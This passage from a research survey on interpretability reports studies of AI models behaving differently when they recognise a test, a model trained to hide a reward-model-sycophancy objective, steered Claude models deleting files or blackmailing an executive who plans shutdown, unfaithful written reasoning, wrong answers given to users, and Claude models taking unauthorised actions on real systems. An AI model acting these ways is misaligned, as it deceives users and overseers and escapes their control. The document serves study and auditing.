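He gives a rough estimate for language models, based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately because they can have different roles. About 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on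 how many weak activations one includes.

The essay attracted wide attention and some sharp replies, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises from an article in MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind AxBench, called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC, the organisation behind AlgZoo, said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

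Hilton's objection would still apply even if every neuron had a clear description. ARC could describe several neurons in its 432-parameter network but could not estimate the network's accuracy from the weights.

### Goodfire's three tests

Potts was responding to an informal essay. The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The paper tested three ways in which neurons might be a poor unit of study.

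An explanation can be short only if the model's computation is sparse, with few neurons mattering much on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3 and bottom 3 per cent of its values.

A neuron might have too many roles to describe. To test this, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. The baselines for this part include random directions in place of neurons. This control is necessary because Heap and colleagues found that even a random network can yield features that are easy to describe.

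AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The description might sound right and still be too vague to use, so a second model had to work from it alone. The second model could tell passages on which the neuron was active from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

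In the hardest version of the prediction test, the second model had to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the estimates in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the estimates repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This is better evidence than the 95 per cent figure, which came from an easy comparison with random text. The description "mentions of Colorado" would let the model tell passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the description were wrong about which words activate the neuron.

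The sparsity result is also an average, so it could hide a large effect on a rare kind of prompt. Relatedly, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response by a pseudonymous writer, argues that people want interpretability largely because models do unexpected things in new situations, so it matters which prompts researchers use to test it.

### Tests outside Goodfire

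Some of the evidence for neurons is older than Cammarata's essay and comes from a different organisation, the independent research laboratory Transluce. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. The two lead researchers on the paper had also led AxBench.

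After Goodfire's paper, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed on each token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

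The group also recalculated Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they did not touch another expert, which processes every token. Counting its neurons as well raises the share to about 18 per cent, or to 12 per cent if one ranks all the neurons together and keeps the strongest. Twelve per cent is still a small share. The absolute number of neurons is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to explain everything a large model does on a single token, though a single behaviour may depend on far fewer.

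Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output shows the connection, since in both cases it raises the score of "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

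A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. That supports Cammarata, but it is a different claim from his 90 per cent. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several standards for a neuron with a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. The "John" neuron lacks a coherent set of inputs but may have a single causal role.

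*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about newer designs, but it suggests that how well single neurons explain a network depends on the network.

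Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on the kind of practical task where SAEs had disappointed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without any training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

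## Why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to users who mentioned harm

Features can also help explain why a test score has changed. In November 2025, Anthropic published preliminary results on a drop in the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released in October 2024. The researchers put together 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent (62 of 129).

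A user might say they plan to get rid of a neighbour's dog and then ask whether chocolate or carrots are poisonous to dogs. The model could refuse to answer. If it answers "carrots" instead, the user gets a false answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the new score could come from a model that no longer represents the right answer. It is equally consistent with a model that still represents the right answer but gives the wrong one about half the time. The perfect score on the plain questions doesn't rule out either explanation, because the harmful statement might change which option the model represents as true.

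### Testing the rival explanations

The researchers checked whether the model still represented the right answer by measuring a "correct answer" feature, which is normally active over the right option in a multiple-choice question. After a harmful statement, the feature was weaker overall, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active over the right option than the wrong one. If the feature means what its label suggests, the model usually still represented the right answer.

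A second possibility was that the model selected the right answer and then reversed it late. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call answer selection heads, normally attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. If a later part of the network had swapped the letters, these heads would still have attended mostly to the right option. But they often attended more to the wrong one, which ruled out a late reversal.

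The remaining explanation was that features related to refusal disturbed the heads. An option's key and the query at the position that collects the answer are both sums of contributions from features. If error terms are left out, the attention score, which compares the two, is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = q \cdot k = \sum_m \sum_n q_m \cdot k_n$$

Here $q_m$ is what feature $m$ contributes to the query, and $k_n$ is what feature $n$ contributes to the key. Anthropic had introduced this way of explaining attention in July 2025.

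On ordinary questions, a query feature for needing an answer combines with the "correct answer" feature in the key and raises attention to the right option. When the prompt includes a harmful statement, this effect remains, but a refusal feature in the query also combines with harm-detection features in the key and lowers attention to that option. The table illustrates these opposing effects with invented numbers for the question about dogs.

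| Pair of features | Chocolate (right) | Carrots (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer needed, correct answer | +3.0 | 0 |
| Refusal, harm detection | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| Total score | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Share of attention between the two | 43% | 57% |

The head now attends more to carrots than to chocolate. Without the refusal feature, chocolate would score 3 and carrots 0, and chocolate would get 95 per cent of the attention.

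The researchers had expected the refusal feature to act directly against the "correct answer" feature, but they found almost no interaction between the two. To judge which interactions were unusually strong, they measured 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer selection head. The interaction between the refusal and harm detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average.

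### What suppressing one feature proves

The researchers named the refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because it is also active in ordinary conversations where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When they steered against it, accuracy on the questions with harmful statements rose from 48.1 to 93 per cent. Steering only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers gave the same result, so the improvement is less likely to have come from a general disturbance of the model.

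This is strong evidence that the feature causes most of the errors. It is also evidence that the model still had the right answers. The researchers suppressed the same feature for every question, and that change contains no information about whether a particular answer is A or B, so the information must have come from elsewhere in the model.

The experiment does not show that the account is complete. In the invented example, reducing harm detection on chocolate should work just as well as suppressing the refusal feature. When the researchers tried this kind of change in the real model, it did not consistently restore the right answers, although making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81 per cent. They suggest that the model may assess harm through several features spread over many layers. They also found that parts of the activations not captured by any feature interacted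 with the refusal feature in ways they could not fully characterise.

The experiment also does not settle whether the withholding is strategic, meaning that the model reasons in several steps about how to keep the answer from the user. The traced mechanism does not require such reasoning, since the model can choose the wrong option simply because its attention to the right one has dropped. Consistently misleading the user would also have pushed accuracy towards zero, not towards 50 per cent. But the researchers did not establish how the model assesses harm before the refusal feature acts, and some reasoning could take place at that stage.

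The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 100 per cent even with the harmful statements. Later training therefore introduced the errors, although it may have done so by adapting an existing mechanism. The researchers found signs of similar interactions when users list medical symptoms and the model refers them to a doctor.

### Attribution graphs

The harm study compared explanations that the researchers had thought of in advance. Anthropic had already developed a method for tracing a model's steps without guessing them first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features led to one output on one prompt and how they affected each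 other.

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which more interpretable parts stand in for the MLPs. These parts come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it can take over the MLP's work. Each feature reads the running total $x^\ell$ at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

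$$a^\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The list $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of the features that take their input at layer $\ell$. The function $\sigma$ sets weak strengths to zero, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

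Replacing all the MLPs at once changes the model's behaviour considerably. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and they copy the original model's attention patterns. These additions guarantee that the local version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

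The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. If one feature contributes 2, another 1.5 and a third −0.5, the input is 3. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The researchers then sort related features into groups by hand.

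Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained the second route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model also used a shortcut.

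A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is good evidence for the intermediate step, because someone who knew only that the model answers "Austin" would have had no reason to expect it.

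Some graphs contradicted what the researchers expected. For example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active after a line ending in "grab it" and before the next line began, whereas the researchers had thought the model would choose rhymes only at the end of a line. When they injected features for a chosen word at that point in 25 other poems, the model ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

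### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly. Asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method, with two main paths that run in parallel:

- **Approximate size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

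Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This method differs from the circular one that the small network uses to add modulo 113, although Lindsey and colleagues mention other research that found a version of the circular method in large language models.

The last-digit path depends on what the researchers call lookup-table features, which respond to particular combinations, such as 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature is active when its total input is positive, and each of the two numbers makes its own contribution to that total. Let $p$ be the contribution of the first number (including any constant) and $q$ that of the second. Then

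$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left would be positive. At least one term on the right would then have to be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A single step therefore cannot detect sums in general.

Interventions largely confirmed the two paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When the features for a number ending in 9 were suppressed, it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8 in 98, but adding 6 to itself would give 92, not 91.

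The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The researchers also traced the answer within the conversation where they asked about the method, in case the question had changed it, and found the same features. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed because it produced correct answers. The false explanation is therefore not evidence that the model intended to deceive. But an evaluator who graded only the text would mark both the answer and the explanation as correct.

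In another example, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers gave it a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. The graph showed it working backwards from 4 to 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the written reasoning changed to match. On an easier problem that it could solve, the model reached the right answer whatever the person suggested.

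### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. They describe the examples as existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in the case shown but may not operate elsewhere. For instance, the graph for Dallas alone doesn't show how often the model reasons through an intermediate step.

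Error terms can hide the important part of a computation because they feed into other nodes but have no traceable inputs. In one test, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal.

The original graphs also take attention patterns as given. In one multiple-choice example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on text after "(B)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. The graphs would also have missed the mechanism in the harm study, which works by changing where the heads attend. The July 2025 method was designed to explain these attention patterns.

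A graph may also misrepresent the steps in between. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes one cause, found in a toy model whose true circuit was known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, and the usual penalties on the number of active features can encourage this. The resulting graph would link Dallas directly to Austin even if the model always used Texas as an intermediate step.

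Lindsey and colleagues therefore caution against using the graphs to certify that a model is safe. They would treat an audit that found nothing wrong as only modest evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed a problem.

### Improvements in 2026

Other groups can now use the method without access to Claude. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list independent implementations for open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and intervening on groups of features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses such graphs to study planning in open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to a model that also processes images, though human experts still had to derive the final circuits.

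*ADAG* (2026) automates that work. Its program traces the graphs, sorts their parts into groups and describes what activates each group and what each group promotes. The researchers tested it on the two-step route through Texas, which Arora and colleagues had also found in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it on a collection of questions about state capitals instead of a single prompt.

Long prompts are hard to graph because every token has its own nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the number of nodes by using features averaged over a whole conversation turn. One test gave a model twelve paragraphs of instructions, then a question designed to make one of them relevant. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" made the paragraph requiring step-by-step solutions relevant. For all eight questions, the relevant paragraph's share of the influence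 was larger than it was for a neutral question. But the instructions were artificial, and each paragraph covered a distinct subject, which made them easier to tell apart than most real instructions.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also describes a way to check written reasoning with graphs, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the cosine. The method traces selected words in a model's reasoning and condenses the results into a graph for each sentence, to detect where the text and the internal computation disagree.

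These methods still have to approximate the model's activations with a limited set of features. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 alternative that needs no replacement model because it looks for the circuit behind a single prompt in the original model. However, the parts it identifies are mostly whole attention heads and MLPs, which are harder to interpret than features.

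## A perfect safety score from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored low even though it usually still had the right answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the worry was instead that a score was too good. On one test of 100 invented scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 11 per cent of the time.

The scenarios were honeypots, which give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing its techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan may uncover this, and it can delete the incriminating files.

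Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on the model, records that in more than 80 per cent of the honeypots the model remarked that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If it affects behaviour, a test may not predict what happens in ordinary use. Let $w$ be the share of scenarios that the model recognises as tests, $r_1$ its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises them, and $r_0$ its rate when it does not:

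$$\text{measured rate} = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of test scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the others. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.5 per cent, and a test of 100 scenarios would have a 60 per cent chance of finding none. In ordinary use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate would be 10 per cent.

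Counting only the answers that did not mention a test would not have solved the problem. There were fewer than 20 of them, and even if the true rate were 14 per cent, a set of 20 answers would contain no cases about one time in twenty. The model might also have recognised some of those scenarios as tests without saying so.

### Finding a direction for the recognition

Anthropic's researchers first looked for what training had changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model, then used it to compare an early version with the finished one. On several tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise. Activations hardly changed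 on ordinary documents, which served as a control.

A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. If $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the models give a possible next token, the method chooses tokens using

$$s = s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scores 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 in Sonnet 4 gets 3.5. The exaggerated model described scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 had answered the scenario without mentioning a test, but the exaggerated model described it as one. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may encode the information that a scenario is a test even when its answer doesn't mention it.

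The researchers settled on 14 directions to suppress. Four were SAE features whose activation had risen during training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Six were other SAE features, including one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". The last four came from pairs of short texts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". This resembles the difference-in-means method in AxBench, with a single example on each side.

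They then steered against one direction $v$ at a time, at every position in the text:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - c\,v$$

They chose the strength $c$ by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the answers incoherent, and they excluded garbled answers from the results.

### From zero to at most 9 per cent

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but the effect on its behaviour was less consistent. For most directions, the model misbehaved in either none of the honeypot scenarios or 1 to 5 per cent of them, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. The researchers also tried the procedure on two other tests.

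| Test | Mentions a test | Misbehaves | Misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the result as a rise from 0 to roughly 8 per cent and concludes that the tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment. But the 8 per cent comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Even without this selection effect, 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5 to 15 per cent.

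The other results suggest that some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was real. On the honeypots, its worst rate under steering was close to Sonnet 4's 11 per cent, and 100 prompts are too few to tell the two apart. But Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in more than 40 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only a few per cent with its recognition of tests suppressed. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was also more sensitive to the steering, and its honeypot rate sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's. Later training had therefore improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that behaviour also improved in parts of the evaluation where the model had too little context to know it was being tested.

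Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations, with another AI model playing the people and systems around Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing several of the directions again increased misbehaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions. The model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own, and no version scored worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

### Did steering reveal a disposition or disturb the model?

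Steering may put a model into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. The extra misbehaviour could show how Sonnet 4.5 acts when it takes a situation to be real, or the steering could have damaged something that normally prevents misbehaviour.

To check whether steering itself damaged the model, Anthropic steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of a test less than the original steering did, and none of the roughly 1,000 answers contained a misaligned action. Steering in an arbitrary direction at that strength is therefore not enough to cause misbehaviour. The control is less exact for the four directions that came from pairs of texts, because Anthropic scaled those directions separately and their lengths varied.

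Random features also cannot show whether a direction represents more than its label suggests. The "fake or suspicious content" feature raises the scores of words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", so suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it recognises a test. Anthropic considers such an overlap unlikely, partly because none of the text pairs mentions good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. In one of the longer conversations, with this feature suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data labelled "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the policy. It had evidently noticed the wrongdoing, which is evidence against the overlap.

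Other answers look more like the result of steering disrupting the model. In the scenario about the company's techniques, suppressing one direction led the model to delete the files without discussing it. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning, or led it to take every available action without weighing the ethics.

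The researchers also looked for the same link without steering. They collected ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activations of the four features that had risen in training predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance. The features seem to matter in unsteered behaviour but to explain little of it.

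Further experiments could separate the two readings. If the direction represents ethical judgement, suppressing it should also worsen the model's answers to plain questions about right and wrong, which depend little on whether the model thinks it is being tested. If the steering damages reasoning, scores in mathematics and programming should fall at the same steering strength. If the direction represents only the recognition of tests, neither should change much. The most convincing experiment would leave the activations unchanged and use scenarios so realistic that the model does not recognise them as tests. If the model misbehaved about as often there as it did under steering, that would confirm that steering had revealed a real disposition. Anthropic also calls for more realistic tests.

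Even if the disposition is real, passing the test may not have been the model's reason for behaving well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, but Anthropic's experiments do not establish this. Recognising a test might instead remind the model of its ethical principles.

### The auditing game

Anthropic already suspected evaluation awareness when it began steering the model, because it kept mentioning tests. In 2025 Marks and colleagues studied a harder case, in which auditors did not know what was wrong with a model. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

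The objective concerned reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The model had learned that reward models have biases, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It catered to those biases and hid that it was doing so.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not discover the objective.

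The game does not show how much examining the model's internals helped, because every team that had the weights also had the training data. Marks and colleagues had taught the model about the biases partly through documents that described them, so a team that found those documents could learn about the biases without examining any activations. To measure the two contributions separately, the researchers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

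Later work suggests that access to a model's internals can be enough to investigate it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents that used these descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data.

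The descriptions need checking because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate their findings. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

### The Jacobian lens

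Another 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper way to read concepts that a model has not stated. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It works in three steps:

1. Researchers calculate how a small change to the running total at one layer would change the final running total, at the same position and at all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
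2. They average the tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the average table and apply the model's usual final multiplication.

Write $h_\ell(t)$ for the running total at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{end}}(u)$ for the final running total at position $u$. The average table $J_\ell$ and the probabilities $p$ that the lens gives to each word are

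$$J_\ell = \underset{u \ge t}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{end}}(u)}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \qquad\qquad p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell \cdot h_\ell(t))\big)$$

The mean also runs over the prompts, because an activation may promote a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. As before, $W_U$ is the table for the final multiplication, "norm" is the rescaling step, and "softmax" converts scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the final multiplication directly, which works poorly in earlier layers.

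In one demonstration, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently as it copied a sentence about a painting. While it copied, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither word appeared in the model's output.

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Some of this success comes from the method itself,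 which selects directions by their effect on the model's words.

The researchers then returned to evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, using six versions of a scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran each version 30 times.

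| | Unchanged model | Recognition ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The researchers found these directions by a different method from the 14 in the system card, yet the rise in misbehaviour was about as large as the biggest rise reported there. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a quirk of one feature. But both experiments altered the activations, so the intervention itself may still have disturbed the model. In the large majority of runs with the recognition ablated, the model still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons.

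The lens also picked up traces of the hidden objective from the auditing game. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't show them in the model with the objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor in the game would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat".

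The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it does not show how the concepts relate to one another. Its readings are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the layers, and some later readings are too. The paper does not claim that monitoring with the lens would catch every problem. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward improvement on the logit lens, but notes that it shows variables and reveals little about how the model computes them.

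A later version, the R-lens, changes how the calculation traces effects back through the network, which is meant to make readings from early layers more faithful. In October 2026 Anthropic published preliminary results on the J++ lens, which adopts that change and sorts activations into clusters, with a separate average table for each. It then learns a weight for each cluster, which mostly serves to discard clusters that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

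### Internal evidence in incident investigations

By late 2026, Anthropic had real incidents to explain as well as test scores. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

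Records of a model's outputs can show what happened and how often. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident of similar severity. But transcripts may not show why a model acted as it did. A model that mistakes a real system for part of a simulation needs a different remedy from one that represents the system as real and attacks it anyway.

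One reason to use internal evidence, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that lasting progress requires understanding how misalignment arises as well as what happened in each incident. It attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

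A model's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for such causes, but it has become less complete. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and therefore expects methods that read only text to become less reliable.

Evaluation awareness has also become more common. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the effects on its behaviour appear modest. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

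## The dispute over full understanding and practical results

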